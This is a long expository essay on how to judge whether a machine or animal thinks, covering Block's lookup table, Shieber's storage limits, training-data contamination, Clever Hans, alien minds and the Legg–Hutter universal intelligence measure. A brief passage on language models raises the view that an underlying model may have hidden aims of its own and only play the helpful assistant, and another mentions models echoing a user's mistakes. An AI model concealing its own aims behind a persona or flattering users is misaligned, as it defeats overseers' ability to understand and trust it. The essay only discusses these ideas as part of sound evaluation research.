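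Shieber then estimates how much information the universe could store. He assumes that each cell of space about 10^−35 metres across holds one bit, since physics gives no prospect of storing information more finely. Filling the universe this way would give about 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200. The number of possible texts reaches 10^200 at a length of about 670 bits. At one bit per character, that is about 140 words, which people speak in less than a minute. A machine that relied on memory alone would need more storage than the universe could provide to carry on a longer conversation.

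The result depends little on the estimate of the universe's capacity. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits instead of about 10^120, the limit would rise only to about 800 words, or four minutes of talk. Shieber bases the 10^120 figure on work in quantum gravity, according to which a region's surface area limits the information it can hold, however finely the matter inside it divides. He therefore rejects Block's suggestion about infinitely divisible matter.

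In a later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber adds that the machine must also fetch each reply in time. No signal travels faster than light, so a store the size of the universe could not answer within a human lifetime. He calculates that a memorizing machine could keep up a conversation for at most 36.6 seconds if the speed of light is ignored, and about 27 seconds if it is taken into account. A machine with a radius of one mile, storing a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, could do so for less than six seconds.

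Shieber concludes that the objection from memorising machines is invalid. That seems right for any machine that people could build, but it doesn't prove that a system which passes is thinking. He says in his 2007 paper that he defeats only Block's argument and that another argument might succeed. Block had also anticipated the appeal to a storage limit. He points out that such a limit is already a condition on how the machine works inside, so anyone who adds one has conceded that behaviour alone is not enough. He also describes a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. It could carry on for years by solving the same equations repeatedly, without needing vastly more storage, and Block doubts that it would be thinking either.

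### Whether a table could think

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, challenges Block's argument by asking why everyone is so sure that the table is mindless. He agrees that it is absurdly large. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he estimates that a judge could type about 10^367 different messages at each turn, even under rules that exclude most gibberish. Over 50 turns, that gives about 10^18,350 possible sequences of messages (he writes 10^17,500).

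He then supposes that cognitive scientists have written an accurate computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind. The model has beliefs and intentions if any program can. Compilers routinely rewrite code to run faster without changing what it does, for instance by replacing an instruction to repeat a step three times with three copies of the step. Because the conversation lasts only an hour, a long series of such rewritings could turn the whole model into a table of inputs and replies. The program's behaviour would never change, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which it would stop being intelligent. The finished table might therefore be an intelligent program in an unusual format.

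The lack of a clear boundary does not show that the two ends of the series are alike, since a man who loses his hairs one at a time still ends up bald. Block could also say that the thinking happened while the compiler worked out the replies, just as it happened in the programmers' heads in his own story. McDermott answers that the rewriting is purely mechanical. His argument also assumes that an accurate computer model of a mind is possible. Still, it shows that Block's verdict is convincing in large part because he describes a team writing down all the answers, and that the verdict is less obvious for a table with a different history.

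The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room (1980) is a more sweeping objection, and people often confuse it with Block's. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them, and Searle concludes that following a program is never enough for understanding. The best-known reply is that the whole system of man, book and room understands Chinese even if the man does not. McDermott thinks Searle's mistake is to choose one part of a computer, treat it as a person and ask what that person would understand. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that the rulebook must contain a general method for arithmetic, because the questioner can ask for sums in Chinese with any numbers and no finite book can list them all. This shows that the room does more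 than look things up. It would not persuade Searle, whose objection applies equally to a program that calculates, and no conversation could settle the matter, because he grants from the start that the answers are perfect.

### The questions judges really ask

Shieber's formula assumes that the judge draws questions uniformly at random from all possible ones, which no judge does. McDermott counts about 7 × 10^988 strings of 500 typed characters, and all but a tiny fraction are gibberish. A program that always replied "Sorry, what?" could therefore pass a test that sampled uniformly, because that is a sensible reply to gibberish. The judge has to draw from a narrower range, such as questions that a person might actually ask, and the result then applies only to that range.

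In a footnote, Shieber observes that a real judge can build each question on the answers so far, which could make errors much rarer than his formula suggests. This is probably true when the judge is skilled and follows up anything suspicious. But the formula can't be used to calculate the error rate for this kind of questioning, and a judge with predictable habits could make errors more common. The judges in the American three-player games mostly made small talk and seldom tested knowledge or reasoning, so a system with a good stock of small talk would face few questions outside it.

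Block proposed a hybrid machine that combines a fairly small store of conversations with a bag of tricks like ELIZA's. It would only have to do as well as most people, who get bored, misread sentences and ramble. McDermott replies that nobody has ever produced such a machine, and that the chatbots of his day were "ridiculously easy to expose". He argues that a program that shrank the table of conversations to a manageable size and still passed would have had to solve the hard problems of language and knowledge, so it would be unfair to call its methods tricks. This argument is persuasive for a long and searching conversation, but less so for five minutes of chat about the weather, which may require solving very few of those problems.

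The analogy with interactive proofs has another gap. In the example of the two networks, the verifier knows which one the coin selected and can mark each answer right or wrong. A judge in conversation has no answer key and has to decide whether each reply was sensible. Block doubts that anyone can define "sensible" without relying on the idea of intelligence.

If a system answers 40% of questions sensibly and evades the rest, and the judge also accepts two-thirds of the evasions, its apparent success rate is 80%. That is above the 75% pass mark, although its true rate is below the 50% threshold. Asking more questions makes the system more likely to pass, because a larger sample brings its score closer to 80%. Shieber's exponential protects the judge against unlucky samples, but not against a mistake the judge makes consistently.

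### Systems that have seen the test

Large language models fall between Block's table and a general method. According to Choi's paper, a system memorises if its description has to grow as it gives more answers, and it knows a subject if a description of fixed size can produce an unlimited number of correct answers. A printed multiplication table needs a new entry for each new pair of numbers, while the rules for long multiplication fit on one page and work for numbers of any length.

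A language model is stored mainly as its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these have far too little capacity to hold anything like Block's table. Choi calculates that even a table for every 100-word conversation, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would take about 10^403 bits. But the weights can hold many passages from the training text alongside more general methods, and a single correct answer does not show which of the two produced it. The storage limit therefore rules out a system that has memorised everything, but not one that has memorised the answers to a particular test.

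Researchers call it training-data contamination when the text a system learned from includes a test's questions or answers. This can happen without anyone cheating, for example when researchers publish a test, other people post solutions online, and a developer later collects those pages along with millions of others.

Suppose a system can solve 40% of problems of some kind, but has also memorised the answers to half of a published test with 1,000 questions. It gets all of the memorised half right and 40% of the other half, for a total of 70%. With a pass mark of 65%, Shieber's formula puts the chance that a system with a true rate below 50% would pass at less than 1 in 5 billion, so a judge would wrongly conclude that this system's true rate is at least 50%. The formula is correct, but it requires questions drawn at random from all problems of that kind. These were not, because the system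 was far more likely to have seen them than others.

The judge can try to separate the two explanations by altering the questions. Changing the numbers or conditions in a problem keeps the method of solution the same but makes the memorised answer wrong. If the system then gives the answer to the original problem, that is strong evidence of recall, since solving the new version would hardly ever produce that answer. The judge can also write new questions after the system's training has ended. In the example, the score would fall from 70% to 40%. Tests such as the ARC-AGI puzzles rely on this kind of novelty throughout.

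A system may score lower on new questions because they are harder, not because it memorised the old answers. The judge can check this by giving both sets to people, or to systems trained before the original test was published. If they do equally well on both sets, memorisation becomes the more likely explanation for another system's lower score. An unchanged score can also mislead, because a system that has seen hundreds of nearly identical problems may cope with new numbers but fail when the structure of the problem changes. Contamination does not show that a system lacks the ability, since it may have seen the answer to a problem it could have solved anyway. Once new questions enter the training text, later systems may have memorised those answers too.

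### Watching someone else's test

Shieber warns that an interactive proof convinces only the verifier who took part. In the networks example, the record of a successful exchange is just a list of correct guesses, which anyone who knew the coin tosses could have written. An onlooker cannot tell whether the tosses were random and secret.

Conversations have the same weakness. If a presenter asks only questions that the system's programmers have prepared for, the audience sees a fluent performance but learns nothing about the system's general ability. Computer scientists call this a "cooked demo". Shieber says the only way to be sure that a demonstration isn't cooked is to ask the questions oneself, and that language researchers had therefore learned to distrust published transcripts. A reviewer of his paper objected that readers of scientific papers are in much the same position, since they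 did not run the experiments. Shieber agrees, and answers that they rely on a system of publication in which false results tend to fail when others repeat the experiments. A judge who cannot question an AI directly can similarly check whether independent people got the same result with their own questions.

The second warning is that a system may be relaying someone else's answers. The man who played two grandmasters against each other did this by passing each one's moves to the other. Cryptographers call a version of this "mafia fraud". For example, an impostor posing as a bank's customer starts a separate exchange with the real customer, forwards the bank's challenges to the customer and sends the customer's responses back. The responses are correct, so the bank accepts the impostor.

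Shieber wrote a six-line program that takes part in two Turing tests at once and passes each judge's messages to the other judge. Both judges may correctly report an excellent conversation with an intelligent partner, because they were talking to each other. To prevent this, someone has to control what the system can communicate with during the test.

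## Recognising a mind unlike the human one

A system that answers without a stored script or a hidden helper can still fail a conversation test because it does not think like a person. The psychologist Robert French illustrates this in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) with an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there try to define flight but give up, because a thrown pebble moves through the air, smoke stays up and a penguin has wings and feathers, yet none of them seems to be flying. Instead, the philosophers compare an inventor's machine with a real seagull on two radar screens. They can run any experiment they like, and they certify that the machine flies only if they can never tell which is which.

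Bullets and soap bubbles correctly fail this test, but so do helicopters, jet aeroplanes, bats and hummingbirds, which can fly. French concludes that the islanders are testing for flying like a seagull, and that Turing's game likewise tests for thinking like a human.

In French's analogy, islanders test whether something can fly by checking whether it can pass for a seagull, and they admit that failing proves nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Turing in the same way, since he never claimed that an intelligent machine must be able to converse with people. French agrees, and accepts that anything that passed Turing's test would be intelligent. But a helicopter's failure to pass for a seagull doesn't show whether it can fly. Turing's test also doesn't measure degrees of intelligence, although spiders, sparrows, dogs and eight-year-old children clearly differ in how intelligent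 they are.

### Flugly the teddy bear

French also thought that no machine could pass without having lived something like a human life. He proposed "subcognitive" questions, which probe the associations people form unconsciously. The judge first asks a sample of people these questions, then asks both witnesses the same ones and decides that the human is the witness whose answers are closer to the sample's average.

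Some of these tasks rely on timing. People recognise "butter" as a word faster after seeing "bread" than after "dog", so the judge can compare reaction times. Others look like ordinary questions, such as how plausible "Flugly" is, from 0 to 10, as a child's name for a teddy bear or as the surname of a glamorous film star. Another asks how good dry leaves are as hiding places. Many people remember hiding in them, although no definition of dry leaves mentions this use.

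These associations depend on the body as well as on culture. French imagines someone like other people except that their eyes are on their knees. Cycling, crawling and wearing long trousers would be different for this person, and enough questions would reveal the difference, although nobody thinks that the position of the eyes matters to intelligence. French doesn't think banning such questions would help, because any good test of intelligence has to ask about categories and analogies, and the answers draw on the same associations.

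In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, the computer scientist Peter Turney (2001) agreed that a truly alien intellect would fail Turing's game, but denied that answering French's questions requires having lived a human life. He answered some of them with AltaVista, a search engine that then covered about 350 million web pages. To rate the name "Flugly", he counted how often words beginning with "Flu" appeared within ten words of "actress", "accountant" or "bear", and adjusted for how common each of those words was. He allowed himself one attempt and fixed the scoring in advance. The name scored 1 out of 10 for the actress, 2 for the accountant and 10 for the bear, the order French had given.

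This evidence is weaker than it looks. Turney's scoring always gives the lowest item 1 and the highest 10, so only the order and the accountant's score could have come out wrong, and a random order would be right one time in six. The actress's score is based on a single web page. Turney also chose the search terms himself, saying he was testing only the unconscious part of the task. Still, it is striking that such a crude method had any success.

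French wrote in *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000) that only a "physical, social and behavioural carbon copy" of a human could pass the Turing test. In *Dusting Off the Turing Test* (2012), he accepted that a machine with recordings of what millions of people had seen, heard and said might build a network of associations close enough to a person's to pass. Language models have since passed text versions of the test, though with judges who had not polled people beforehand. French was therefore probably wrong about what a machine needs to pass. His point about seagulls doesn't depend on that, because a system whose associations differ from a person's would still fail.

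### What Clever Hans could do

Researchers who study animals have always had to judge minds that cannot play Turing's game. Their best-known lesson comes from Clever Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers to sums, named the days on which dates fell and identified musical notes. He also answered when other people asked the questions, which made deliberate trickery unlikely.

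In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst compares the horse's answers when the questioner knew the solution with its answers when nobody did. The horse's owner, von Osten, whispered one number in its ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the answers. In a test on calendar dates, he got 4 of 14 right even though the questioner did not know the answers. Pfungst then learned that the horse's keeper, who was standing nearby, had known those four.

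To find out which sense the horse Hans was using, Pfungst fitted him with blinders. Hans strained to see round them, so in some trials nobody could be sure whether he had seen the questioner.

| Blinders | Right, questioner out of sight | Right, unclear | Right, questioner in sight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | 6% of 35 | 18% of 11 | 89% of 56 |
| Small | 24% of 25 | 72% of 39 | 82% of 44 |

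Von Osten counted the unclear trials as ones in which Hans could not see the questioner. With the small blinders, that would put Hans's score on such trials at about 53%, and he would appear to do quite well without seeing the questioner.

Pfungst eventually spotted the cue. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, their heads jerked up slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst could make Hans tap any number by deliberately moving his own head, and make him fail by keeping still. Onlookers who did not know about the movement never noticed it, however closely they watched.

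Von Osten had done experiments too, and they had misled him. He believed Hans could hear questions he spoke only inwardly. When he blocked the sound, for instance with lined ear-muffs, Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong. When he left a path for the sound, Hans got all 28 right. Pfungst repeated both tests, and Hans got some answers right that should have been impossible if von Osten's theory were true. Hans also did just as well when Pfungst did not ask the question even inwardly. Von Osten had expected the horse to fail in certain trials and had probably changed his own movements without knowing it. His results seemed to confirm his belief because he was also giving Hans the cues.

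The horse Clever Hans could not add, but he could read movements that almost no human in the yard could see. People overlooked this ability because they were so interested in his supposed arithmetic.

### Morgan's canon and its critics

In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had already proposed a rule against mistakes like von Osten's. The rule, known as Morgan's canon, is that researchers should never explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. Anyone who followed it would have looked for a signal before crediting Hans with arithmetic.

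Many psychologists treat Morgan's canon as a preference for simple explanations, which *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* calls a misrepresentation that began within a few years of its publication. Morgan himself wrote that simplicity "is no necessary criterion of truth". Clatterbuck and Sober think he had a better argument, which assumes that any animal with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If both assumptions are true, an animal with the higher faculty should do something that the lower one could not achieve alone, and a researcher who sees no such behaviour has no reason to credit the animal with the higher faculty.

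Neither assumption clearly holds for an AI system. A language model did not acquire its abilities in the order animals did, and it can write a competent essay about keeping one's balance even though it has no body. Researchers who apply the canon to AI therefore need another justification for it.

Critics argue that Morgan's canon biases researchers towards denying abilities that animals have, and that researchers should accept whichever explanation the evidence favours, whether it involves a higher or a lower ability. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people who agree that the canon is about simplicity still disagree about what counts as simple. For example, one sophisticated ability might explain a dozen observations that would otherwise require a dozen basic abilities, and it isn't obvious which account is simpler.

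The encyclopedia also describes a more modest reading, in which the canon protects against the habit of seeing human traits everywhere. On this reading, a researcher has to show that basic mechanisms cannot explain a behaviour before proposing a more complex explanation. This is sensible advice, but it guards only against overestimating an animal's mind.

### Tests that suit the animal

The opposite mistake often comes from a test that suits people better than it suits the animal. Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy's *What Young Chimpanzees Know about Seeing* (1996) tested whether chimpanzees understand that others can see. A chimpanzee could beg for food from either of two people, one of whom could not see it because of, for example, a blindfold or a bucket over the head. The chimpanzees mostly begged from both alike, although they preferred a person facing them to one whose back was turned.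 The natural conclusion was that they did not understand seeing.

Brian Hare, Josep Call and colleagues suspected that the task was the problem, because wild chimpanzees compete for food far more than they ask for it. In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), they put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room containing two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant. Subordinates normally give up food that a dominant wants, so what the dominant could see mattered to them, and they went for the hidden piece more often than the visible one. When the researchers made the barrier transparent, this preference disappeared, which suggests that the subordinates were not just attracted to food beside a barrier.

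Povinelli's group later failed to reproduce the preference. Call and others found it again when the two pieces of food were further apart, and blamed the failure on a cramped layout that gave the animals little to gain from choosing carefully. Sceptics can also argue that the chimpanzees had learned a rule such as "avoid food that a dominant is facing", without any concept of seeing. The experiment shows that the chimpanzees used information about another animal's line of sight, which the begging test had largely failed to reveal, but it leaves open how they did so.

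Chimpanzees had used sticks to reach food in experiments, but elephants offered sticks had not. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Preston Foerder, Moira Galloway and colleagues (2011) point out that an elephant holds a stick with its trunk, which interferes with its ability to smell the food. They hung fruit out of reach of Kandula, a young elephant at the National Zoo in Washington, and gave him both sticks and a large cube. He never used a stick to get the fruit. After several sessions without success, he rolled the cube under the fruit, stepped onto it and reached up. Later, when the cube was not available, he used a tyre in the same way.

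Kandula is only one animal, and he may have learned something useful from playing with the cube. But his use of the tyre is hard to explain as a habit tied to one object. By changing the tool, the experimenters removed only a difficulty unrelated to problem-solving, so Kandula still had to find a way to reach the food.

### Whether a mind could defy interpretation

Chimpanzees and elephants want food and live among the same kinds of objects as people do, so researchers can guess what would suit them. Philosophers disagree about whether a mind could be so different that such guesses would always fail.

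Donald Davidson argued in *Radical Interpretation* (1973) and *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that if nobody can interpret a creature as having largely true and consistent beliefs, nobody has a reason to think it has beliefs at all. He starts with the problem of understanding a stranger whose language nobody else speaks. An interpreter could work out the meanings of the stranger's words from the stranger's beliefs, or the beliefs from the meanings, but at first knows neither. The interpreter therefore has to assume that the stranger is mostly right about obvious things, so that a sentence the stranger utters whenever it starts to rain is probably about rain. Without this assumption, the sentence could mean anything.

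Thomas Nagel argues in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that what exists does not depend on what people can understand. He imagines people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They could not understand general relativity, but they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing to understand. Other beings might likewise understand things that ordinary adults cannot.

Davidson's defenders can answer that adults and nine-year-olds still agree about rain, chairs and dinner, and would recognise one another as thinkers. Davidson also allows for partial failures of understanding. To refute him, Nagel's defenders need a mind with which humans share almost nothing. They might try to reach one through a chain, in which humans understand a second kind of being, which understands a third, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly suggests that qualified translators could enable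 any two intelligent agents to converse. Davidson had considered such a chain, in which a Saturnian whom humans can understand claims to be translating the language of Pluto. He asked how the humans could tell that the Saturnian was translating anything.

This is a good reply about what evidence we have, but a weak one about whether Plutonians think. If they do, they do so whether or not anyone on Earth can check the translation. A judge can accept that there may be minds no human could detect, and still hold that this possibility is no reason to credit any particular system with one. In practice, the harder cases are those where a judge understands enough of what a system does to see that it is solving problems, but cannot follow all of its thoughts.

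### What any problem-solver might share

How much a judge could expect to have in common with an alien depends partly on whether they would have faced the same problems. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, thought they would, because every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and needs ideas of objects, causes and goals to manage them. He considered an alien that perceives whole scenes at once without dividing them into things. The features of a 50-feature scene can combine in about a quadrillion ways, and no two scenes match in every respect, so the alien would hardly ever meet the same thing twice and could not learn from experience.

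Minsky's argument about arithmetic starts with an experiment in which he and his student Daniel Bobrow worked through the simplest possible computer programs. These were written as Turing machines, the basic sets of rules Turing described in 1936. Among the first few thousand, most stopped, erased their data or went round in circles. Every program that did anything interesting performed a form of counting, repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky infers that any mind that develops by searching through simple processes will come across counting long before it finds an alternative.

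Minsky adds that no other system is only slightly different from arithmetic. If someone tries to leave out the number 4 and says that 2 + 2 = 5, then 5 has to be even, the numbers after it have to change too, and the result is ordinary arithmetic with different names for the numbers. If someone treats 139 and 145 as the same number, 6 becomes 0 and 4 + 5 becomes 3. He calls such systems useless for keeping track of real things. That goes too far, since clocks and the days of the week work on the same principle, but people who use clocks still need ordinary arithmetic to count objects.

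Minsky calls his own arguments "very weak" and thinks they may apply only to the early stages of a mind's development, when survival and control of the physical world still matter to it. His experiment also measures simplicity by Turing's rules, and a mind that used different basic operations might find ideas in a different order.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher took the other side in *Extraterrestrial Science*, from the same 1985 collection. He argues that a science depends on the senses, needs and interests of whoever does it as well as on nature, so there can be more than one science even though there is only one nature. He imagines jellyfish-like creatures in a murky sea with few solid objects to count or measure. Their mathematics might compare quantities without using numbers, and their theories might divide up nature in ways that do not correspond to human ones.

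Minsky could say that even these creatures have to ration food and time, so counting would benefit them. Rescher could say that they might ration by comparing amounts, without counting. Neither claim can be tested without an alien to study. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Minsky only needs enough common ground to start a conversation, while Rescher doubts that this common ground would lead to the same physics. A judge could reasonably begin with counting and scarce resources without taking unfamiliar theories as a sign of stupidity.

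### Language models as alien minds

Language models get this common ground from human writing. They learn human ways of talking about numbers, objects and causes without having to discover them. This makes them look familiar, perhaps misleadingly so. Freire and colleagues compare the effect to seeing faces in clouds and call it "linguistic pareidolia", the impression of a human-like mind that comes from language alone. They think people may get this impression even when they know they are talking to a program. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) also warn of the opposite error, "mind blindness", which is much like the chauvinism in Block's story about the Martians.

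In Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, scientists catalogue the shapes formed by a thinking ocean but never learn what part the shapes play in its thought. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) use the novel to introduce a similar possibility about language models, which they distinguish from other things people mean when they call AI alien. Some people mean that its strengths and weaknesses don't match human ones. Others are referring to a theory about character, in which a model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of people, and further training selects one of them, the helpful assistant. On a rival view, the underlying system has its own aims and is only playing the assistant. If so, a judge who talks to the assistant learns about that role but perhaps very little about the underlying system.

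Pierucci and colleagues suggest that a model may use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They claim people might locate such a distinction inside a model, change it and measure the effect on the model's behaviour, and still be unable to say what it was about. This would be more than a missing word, because people can understand a distinction they have no word for. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, and English speakers can easily learn the difference.

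They support this partly with mathematics. There are infinitely many finite descriptions, but they are countable, meaning they could be put in a numbered list. An idealised model whose internal states vary continuously has too many possible properties for any such list, so some properties must lack a description. This is correct but shows little about minds, because the same is true of the possible properties of a thermometer. The important question is whether a trained model *uses* any of the indescribable properties, which Pierucci and colleagues say is still an open empirical question.

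The existing evidence can't show whether AI models have thoughts beyond human reach, because researchers have usually looked inside models for human concepts such as truth, refusal or sentiment. They have found many of them, but a search that starts from human labels will find things that match those labels. Researchers have also found some unfamiliar mechanisms. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that models represent the days of the week in a circle, and that this circle plays a part in calculations with days. Few people would report counting days this way, but they can understand the circle once they see it, so it is an unfamiliar way of reaching a familiar answer rather than a thought beyond human reach.

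A newer method describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language and then tries to rebuild the activity from the description. A more accurate reconstruction indicates that the description kept more of the information. This partly answers Davidson's worry about the Saturnian, since it checks that the translator is passing something on. But it doesn't guarantee that a human reader understands the description, because the wording could carry information that only the rebuilding program picks up.

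### Testing an unfamiliar system

Judges can apply most of these lessons without deciding whether a system has a mind. Suppose an AI controller runs a town's water pumps. It uses no language, and an engineer thinks it anticipates demand instead of just reacting to it.

The engineer should first remove cues. For example, an operator may tend to open a certain valve just before demand rises, and the controller may have learned to respond to the valve. As in the tests of Hans, the people present during a trial should not know the right response. The engineer should also decide beforehand how to count unclear results. With a language model, the cue is often in the wording of the question. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin suggest checking what a system does when the user is confident but wrong. A model that repeats the user's mistake may also have relied on the user's hints for its earlier correct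 answers.

If the controller does badly, the engineer should test it in a different medium before concluding that it cannot anticipate. It may be able to adjust the pumps only once an hour, which would handicap it as the stick handicapped Kandula. A judge testing a language model can put the same problem in words, a diagram or computer code, since one form may demand an extra skill, as Hu and Frank's direct questions about grammar did.

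Next, the engineer can put an obstacle in the controller's way. The psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), contrasts iron filings with Romeo. If a card covers a magnet, the filings press against the card forever, but Romeo climbs the wall to reach Juliet. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin take a similar idea from the biologist Michael Levin, who regards cognition as skill in reaching goals, whatever the system is made of. The obstacle has to be new to the system. Minsky notes that coral animals build structures larger than the pyramids but cannot use the same machinery to solve a wide range of new problems. If the engineer closes the main pipe and the controller keeps the town supplied through smaller pipes it has never used for this purpose, that is better evidence of a flexible goal than months of normal service.

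Finally, the engineer should test the simplest rival explanation that fits all the results so far, which here might be that the controller follows a timetable. Demand usually rises at six in the morning, so the controller may just start the pumps at a quarter to six every day. On a public holiday, when the town gets up at nine, it would then start them three hours too early. If it starts them shortly before nine, this timetable cannot explain the result, though the engineer should still check whether the controller has learned a second timetable for holidays.

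## Scoring ability on problems the system has not seen

A pump controller that copes with one public holiday has solved only one new problem. To measure how capable it is, or compare it with another controller, a judge needs many new problems and a way to combine the results into a score. The most ambitious proposal uses every problem that a computer could set.

### Every environment at once

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent wins a dollar if it guesses how many will land heads. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. Nobody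 has to explain the game in words, so the same set-up works for a person, a dog or a program.

The formal definition is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

π is the agent, μ is an environment and Υ(π) is the agent's score. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with each extra bit of complexity. Σ sums the weighted rewards over all environments a computer could simulate.

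There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because they think intelligence includes a preference for simple explanations. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would get a very low score. Chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one, so it has little weight. A crude program that records which actions have worked would score higher, because it does slightly better than chance in almost every environment.

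### Two agents and three levers

Suppose only three environments exist, and in each the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. In the first, pressing the left lever always earns a reward. In the second, the agent earns a reward whenever it switches levers. In the third, a light shows which lever will give a reward. One agent always presses left and never learns. Another works out the rule in each environment, but loses 40% of the reward while it is learning.

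| Environment | Always-left agent | Learning agent | Weight on machine A | Weight on machine B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left pays | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Switching pays | 0 | 0.6 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| The light shows which pays | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

On machine A, the shortest programs for the three environments are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. The always-left agent scores 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/8 × 0.5, or about 0.56, and the learning agent scores about 0.53. Machine B has a built-in command for alternating, so the second environment now has the shortest program. The always-left agent drops to 0.25, while the learning agent still scores 0.53. The agents behaved identically in both cases, and the ranking changed only because the programming language used to describe the environments changed.

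Legg and Hutter point out that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translation program. Changing the machine therefore changes K by at most the length of that program, which they expect to be small for reasonable machines. But K is an exponent in their formula, so a translation program of only 10 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that the choice of machine can almost entirely determine an agent's score. In one environment, one first action leads to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, and another leads to "hell", with no reward at all. On a suitably chosen machine, this environment has 99.9% of the weight. Any agent whose first action leads to heaven then scores above 0.999, however foolishly it acts afterwards, and any agent that starts with the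 other action scores below 0.001. Leike and Hutter also show that, on some machine, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score. The paper calls the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are contrived. The obvious remedy would be to require a natural machine, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". One could require a machine that translates easily to and from a standard machine, but somebody would still have to choose the standard.

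### Why nobody can calculate it

Even with an agreed machine, K cannot be computed in general. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, someone would have to check what all the shorter programs do. Some of these would never stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will stop. A researcher who finds a short program knows that K is at most its length, but cannot always rule out a shorter one. The sum also covers infinitely many environments, each of which may continue forever. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the formula as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

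A judge could try to approximate the score by sampling environments according to their weights, but most of the sample would be trivial. About 95% of the weight falls on roughly 16 environments with a complexity of four bits or less, according to *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010). *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) similarly criticises the score because almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet they have almost no effect on it. A genius who was careless with easy problems would therefore score badly.

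### A test that can stop at any time

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a practical test that would suit any examinee, whatever its speed or intelligence, without the examiner knowing either in advance. They call it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still have an estimate of the examinee's intelligence. The estimate improves the longer the test runs.

The test starts with very simple environments and allows little time for each. It then moves to more complex ones and allows more time, adjusting to how well the examinee does. A capable examinee soon gets past the trivial environments, which solves much of the sampling problem. To measure complexity, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replace K with a computable quantity, the length of a program plus the logarithm of its running time. A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps would count as 30, because 1,024 is 2^10.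 A program that runs forever can never have the lowest total, so the computer can safely abandon it.

They also restrict the environments. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent acting at random must average zero, so a positive score means the examinee did better than chance. No environment may have a "heaven" or "hell", a state in which later actions make no difference.

In a timed test, an examinee could press buttons at random until it happened to be ahead, then stop and keep its good average. To prevent this, the scoring ignores more of the examinee's latest actions the longer the examinee sits idle. If it takes 20 actions in the first half of the time and none in the second half, only the first 10 count. If it keeps waiting, its score eventually falls to zero.

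### Twenty people against a simple program

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a simplified version that did not adapt to the examinee or account for speed. They gave it to 20 staff and doctoral students from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard program that keeps a table of how much reward each action tends to bring in each situation.

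The examinee moved around a small network of cells with two other characters, Good and Evil, which left positive and negative rewards behind them respectively. Each of the two repeated a fixed sequence of moves. The examinee could see everything but did not know which character was which. The test used seven networks of three to nine cells, with 350 moves in total. The screen showed neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull for Evil would have given the humans a clue.

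The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More complex patterns reduced both scores, but more consistently for Q-learning than for the people.

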